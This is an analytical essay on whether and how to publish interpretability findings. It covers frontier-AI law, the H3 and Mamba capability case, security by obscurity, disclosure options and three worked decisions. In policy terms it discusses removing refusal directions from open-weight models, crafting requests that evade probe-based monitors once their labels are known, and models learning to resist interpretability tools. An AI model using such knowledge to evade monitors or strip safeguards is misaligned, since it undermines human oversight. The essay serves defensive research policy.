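California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI that took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework. The framework must describe, among other things, how they protect unreleased model weights from unauthorised changes or transfers by outsiders or their own staff. The EU's Code of Practice asks the companies that sign it to protect unreleased model parameters, secure the interfaces that give access to them, and limit how many people can use less secure interfaces.

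Interpretability software that loads the weights is an interface of this kind, so these duties matter for interpretability research. It's less clear how far they extend to its products. Like the weights, a probe consists of learned numbers, but it is a separate file that the model can run without. A log of activations contains no weights. A developer could resolve this by listing probes, dictionaries, activation archives and audit logs in its security framework and naming someone responsible for each.

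## Which interpretability findings to publish

A developer can restrict access to its probes and activation archives, but its researchers also have to decide what to publish about how its models work. Once a finding is published, anyone can read it, and it can't be made secret again.

Researchers may hesitate to publish a finding because it could help companies build stronger models before anyone knows how to make them safe, or because it could help someone defeat a particular model's safeguards. Precautions against one danger often do nothing about the other. For example, telling a developer about a weak safeguard before publication gives it time to fix the weakness, but telling it early about a better model design gives it a head start in building the stronger model.

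### Could a finding speed up AI development?

The case for secrecy rests on the idea that understanding a system makes it easier to improve. In 2023, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued for keeping interpretability work private if it could significantly advance the best models. *The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research*, an essay by Elliot Mckernon for Convergence Analysis, quotes his main reason. Soares expects that if the field ever understands models well enough to make them safe, it will come across serious capability gains first. Researchers who accept this can still publish freely while their tools explain little. But they should build a circle of trusted colleagues now, because a laboratory that waits until it has a dangerous insight may have nobody to share it with.

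In 2023, Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan preferred to decide case by case whether to publish. They would weigh how much a result helps alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) against how much it helps capabilities. Researchers would first show results with obvious commercial uses to a few trusted people, and would publish most others widely. A few of these decisions probably matter far more than the rest, so a record of harmless papers is poor evidence that the next one will be harmless.

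A more optimistic argument compares interpretability research to biosecurity. Masks and better ventilation protect people from a virus without teaching anyone to make a worse one, whereas research into making viruses spread more easily can help attackers more than defenders. General tools for inspecting models may resemble ventilation, because they mostly help people who want to check a model. The comparison is weaker for the safeguards of open-weight models, because attackers can use the same steering methods as developers.

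Barez and colleagues want researchers to weigh the harm of publishing detailed analyses of safety-critical behaviour, and sometimes to withhold those analyses. They reject restrictions on the field as a whole, because openness lets others find mistakes. Their survey includes an example of this, though they use it to make a different point. In 2023, researchers explained how small neural networks learn a kind of abstract arithmetic called group operations. A second team argued in 2024 that the explanation was incomplete and proposed another, and a third showed in 2025 that both were incomplete. If the first team had kept its work private, it might still believe its original account, and a similar mistake about deception in a deployed model could be dangerous.

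Supporters of publication and supporters of secrecy both point out that far more people work on capabilities than on safety, but they draw opposite conclusions. Suppose there are 1,000 safety researchers and 100,000 capability researchers, and a finding makes the safety researchers 1% more productive and the capability researchers 0.05% more productive. That is equivalent to adding 10 safety researchers and 50 capability researchers, which seems to favor secrecy. But if safety has to be ready before models reach some dangerous level, relative speed matters, and the finding gives safety research a percentage boost twenty times as large, which favors publication. Nobody can measure the real numbers well, so this argument can't settle much by itself.

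### The Hungry Hungry Hippos case

The best-known test of the worry about capabilities is H3, a model design that Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) presented in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*. A transformer's attention compares every token with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation. A state space model instead updates a fixed-size recurrent state with each token, so its computation grows much more slowly with length. But these models predicted text worse than transformers, and the researchers wanted to know why.

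They based their diagnosis on interpretability research. Earlier in 2022, Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic had described induction heads, parts of a transformer's attention that find an earlier appearance of the current token and copy what came after it. If "Harry Potter" appears early in a text, an induction head can predict "Potter" the next time "Harry" appears. Olsson and colleagues argued that induction heads account for most of a transformer's ability to learn from its prompt.

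The H3 researchers used two small tests of the skill. In the first, the model has to recall the token that followed a special marker. In the second, it sees pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1", then "a" again, and has to answer "2". Two existing state space models, S4D and Gated State Spaces, did badly:

| Accuracy of two-layer models | Guessing | S4D | Gated State Spaces | H3 | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
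| Token after a marker | 5% | 35.6% | 6.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Value that belongs to a key | 25% | 86.0% | 78.0% | 99.8% | 100% |

H3 adds what the older models lacked. It has a short memory for the most recent tokens and a long one that can keep a value for the rest of the text. In its simplest form, the layer computes

$$Q\odot \mathrm{SSM}_{\mathrm{long}}\big(\mathrm{SSM}_{\mathrm{short}}(K)\odot V\big),$$

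where $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are three linear transformations of the input and $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. When "2" arrives in the example, the short memory contains "a", and the inner multiplication lets the 2 into the long memory. When "a" appears again at the end, the outer multiplication lets the 2 out.

The design also worked on ordinary web text. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better. Among models with about 125 million weights, H3 had a perplexity of 21.0, compared with 24.0 for Gated State Spaces and 20.6 for a transformer. A hybrid of H3 with two attention layers scored 19.6, better than the transformer.

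Gated State Spaces on its own had barely beaten guessing on the first test, but with two attention layers it reached a perplexity of 19.8. The new layer improved perplexity by 3 points when used alone but by only 0.2 in the hybrid, which is the version that the researchers scaled up to 2.7 billion weights. They also needed a faster way to run the calculation on GPUs, which didn't come from interpretability.

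### What came of it

*Mamba* (2023) describes a successor to H3 that simplifies the design and adds selection, which lets each token influence what the model stores and forgets. In a copying test with random gaps between the tokens, H3 got 57.0% right. Giving it a selective inner layer raised this to 99.7%, and the selective layer reached 97.0% even without H3's multiplications, so most of the gain here came from selection. In an induction-heads test, Mamba learned the task on sequences of 256 tokens and still solved it perfectly at over a million. In language modelling, it matched a strong transformer at sizes up to about 1.3 billion weights.

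H3 alarmed some safety researchers. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a forum post about the design, concluded that it was unlikely to become the state of the art but that the risk of publishing deserved more attention. In a reply, Chan wrote that he knew of no capability gain inspired by interpretability that had lasted as models grew. He added that one lasting gain could still have a very large effect, so a few failures prove little. Another commenter thought interpretability research as a whole did more harm than good, because capabilities are easier to improve than alignment and would benefit first. A third objected that one more method hardly helps with a task that is easy because many methods work, but a single workable method for a hard task could help enormously.

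By 2026, Chan's reply had become less reassuring. Developers had released models that combine attention with recurrent layers that need less computation, such as Moonshot's Kimi Linear and the Falcon-H1 family, both cited in *Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (2026). *2Mamba2Furious* (2026) reports a variant of Mamba's successor that matches the accuracy of standard attention using a constant amount of memory. *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026) describes a hybrid whose recurrent layers include short convolutions, which combine a few neighbouring tokens much as H3's short memory does.

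These designs show that the line of research continued, but not how much the discovery of induction heads contributed to it. Researchers already had the test with keys and values before Olsson and colleagues' paper, and DeltaNet developed in parallel with Mamba. People who built state space models had good reason to find out where those models failed. Interpretability probably helped them find the weakness sooner, though perhaps not much sooner.

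Mckernon offers DeepMind's Chinchilla study as another example of an insight that led directly to a stronger model. The study worked out how large a model should be for a given amount of computing power. The result improved models, but the researchers got it by training and comparing many models, without looking inside any. The study is a reason to be careful with AI research in general, but weak evidence about interpretability.

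A finding that changes how companies build models could also set interpretability back. Barez and colleagues note that researchers have developed most current methods on transformers. If companies move to other designs, safety teams' tools may work poorly on the new models.

### Should a safeguard survive publication?

In 1883, the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher must stay secure even if an enemy steals the system and learns its design. Computer scientists call relying on a secret design "security by obscurity." In *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) ask what AI developers can learn from the long dispute over this approach.

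Hall and colleagues accept that hiding a design makes an attack harder, but they object to relying on secrecy, because a flaw exists whether or not anyone publishes it, and a company that depends on secrecy misses the outsiders who would have found it. They want AI developers to state precisely which threats a system doesn't cover and to set up a clear process for reporting flaws. The terms of service of many AI products currently forbid or discourage the tests needed to find those flaws. They also cite a warning from the security expert Bruce Schneier that openness helps only if people study the system and its developers fix the flaws those people find.

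Published attacks can change practice, as the history of anonymised data shows. Companies used to remove the names from private records and release the rest, even though some researchers doubted that this was safe. Organisations changed their habits only after researchers had identified real people in the released data, and by then nobody could recall it. The refusal finding may have had a similar effect, since it gave developers a concrete reason to evaluate an open-weight model as if its refusals had already been removed.

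Kerckhoffs's principle is in some ways a poor fit for AI safeguards. A cryptographer can publish the design of a cipher because the key stays secret and is easy to change. In a live monitor, the probe's coefficients and threshold are the closest thing to a key. Replacing them helps less than changing a cipher's key, because a new probe for the same property on the same model will probably point in a similar direction. An open-weight model's refusals have no equivalent of a key, because the download includes everything that produces them.

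A software company can also send out an update that fixes a flaw for most users, but this doesn't work for open-weight models that people have already downloaded. Hall and colleagues mention a suggestion that AI may be better compared to biosecurity, where flaws are similarly hard to fix.

The principle is still a good test of a safeguard. If a developer's case for releasing a model fails as soon as someone finds the refusal direction, the case was too weak. But publishing the direction can still do harm even when the safeguard fails this test. Researchers may be right both to criticise a safeguard for depending on secrecy and to withhold the details for a while.

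### Between openness and secrecy

Researchers who don't want to publish everything at once have several options, which they can combine. One is coordinated disclosure, in which they report a finding privately to the developer and publish it after an agreed period.

| Option | What it can achieve | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Time for a repair or a second opinion | Nobody can repair the flaw, or somebody else finds it first |
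| Leaving out details | Stops people who can't repeat the work | Readers can easily work out the missing step |
| Sharing with vetted groups | Criticism and replication before publication | A member leaks the finding, or the group shares the authors' blind spots |
| Coordinated disclosure | A repair before attackers learn of the flaw | The developer ignores the report, or can't reach everyone who runs the model |

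Delay is much better at buying a few months than at keeping a permanent secret. Suppose there is a 5% chance each month that somebody else discovers a weakness. The chance that this happens during a three-month delay is

$$1-0.95^3\approx14\%,$$

but over five years it is about 95%. A researcher who expects a repair within three months has a good reason to wait. Without any prospect of a repair, secrecy mainly postpones the harm, though the next generation of models may be better protected by the time the finding comes out.

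Coordinated disclosure worked for the attack that recovered the last layer of commercial models and for the one that exposed hidden reasoning. In both cases, the companies could change their own servers. An open-weight model may have many descendants, each with its own maintainer, so it is harder to decide whom to warn. Hall and colleagues expect AI disclosures to be difficult because a flaw can affect several parties whose interests may conflict. A flaw that reveals training data, for instance, affects the developer, the owner of the data and the people described in the data.

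A developer may also call a finding dangerous because it is embarrassing. An agreed deadline keeps the developer from delaying publication indefinitely, and a government body can act as an intermediary if the researchers and the developer don't trust each other.

### What laboratories have released

Laboratories have been fairly open about general methods. In March 2022, Anthropic published its induction-heads paper in the Transformer Circuits Thread, its public collection of interpretability work. Three months later, it published an alternative activation function, a small change to a model's design that makes more of its neurons understandable. Google DeepMind released the Gemma Scope dictionaries for free to make ambitious safety research easier for outsiders, few of whom could have paid for the training.

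Companies have mostly held back details of particular products. OpenAI removed information from METR's report to protect its intellectual property, and Goodfire left some features out of its service because they could be misused.

Such examples can't show how often a company keeps an interpretability result private because it would lead to a stronger model. A company that does this has no duty to announce it and can still use the result itself. Secrecy inside a company therefore does little to address Soares's worry unless the company also promises not to build on the finding. Mckernon points out that matters could get worse if outside researchers stop publishing, because commercial teams may continue the same work with less caution.

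### Three decisions

Researchers who find a way to train feature dictionaries with less compute should normally publish it with the code. The method is little help to an attacker without a model's weights, and many laboratories can use it to check their own models. Dictionary methods also improve through use, as people find bugs, try them on new models and report where they fail. If the researchers notice that the work also suggests a way to train the models themselves with less compute, they should show it to a few trusted colleagues before publishing. A general theory of how transformers store their features is more likely to suggest such a way than a better dictionary is. People who are new to the field can worry less, since a first project rarely does much good or harm. One commenter on the H3 case made this point, and considered barriers to sharing work toxic for a young field.

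It is harder to decide whether to publish the location of a safeguard in a released open-weight model. The harm from publishing depends on what attackers can already do. They can easily remove ordinary refusal training with known methods, so another paper would help them little. But if the safeguard is a new kind that nobody has broken yet, its exact location could be all an attacker needs, and no update will protect the copies already in use.

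In that second case, the researchers could tell the developer and the main hosting services, and agree on a publication date with them. On that date, they could report that the safeguard fails, how they measured the failure and which models it affects, but leave out the direction, the layer and the working code. Vetted researchers could get the complete version to check the claim. Companies would still learn not to rely on the safeguard, which is most of the public benefit. Leaving out the details won't stop experts for long, because a weakness is often much easier to find once people know it exists. The developer can use the time to change its next model, or to reconsider whether to release that model's weights.

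A company has the strongest case for secrecy when it uses feature labels in a live monitor. Barez and colleagues warn that people who know the labels could write requests that avoid the relevant features. Hall and colleagues describe a similar problem with any published measure, since people start to game it once they know decisions depend on it. Hall and colleagues know of no good parallel in computer security for a system that becomes less useful simply because its full details are public.

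Suppose a monitor catches 90% of harmful requests from people who don't know its labels and 60% from people who do. A separate filter on the model's answers stops 80% of whatever gets past the monitor. The share that gets through both is

$$0.10\times0.20=2\%\qquad\text{or}\qquad0.40\times0.20=8\%.$$

In this example, secrecy prevents three-quarters of the failures, so it is worth having. But a company that knows only the 2% figure won't expect the higher failure rate when the labels leak. Barez and colleagues recommend testing a system before deployment against adversaries who fully know its safeguards, and combining several independent protections. The company could publish the monitor's method and both error rates, show the labels to auditors under confidentiality, and keep the coefficients and threshold secret.

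Future models might also learn from published labels. Barez and colleagues think that sufficiently capable models could store information in ways that resist known interpretability methods, which would start an arms race between models and tools. They don't report a case of this happening. It isn't clear that learning about a probe would give a model enough control over its own activations to evade it. But a developer can easily keep descriptions of the monitors it uses out of its training data, as long as those descriptions aren't scattered across the public web.
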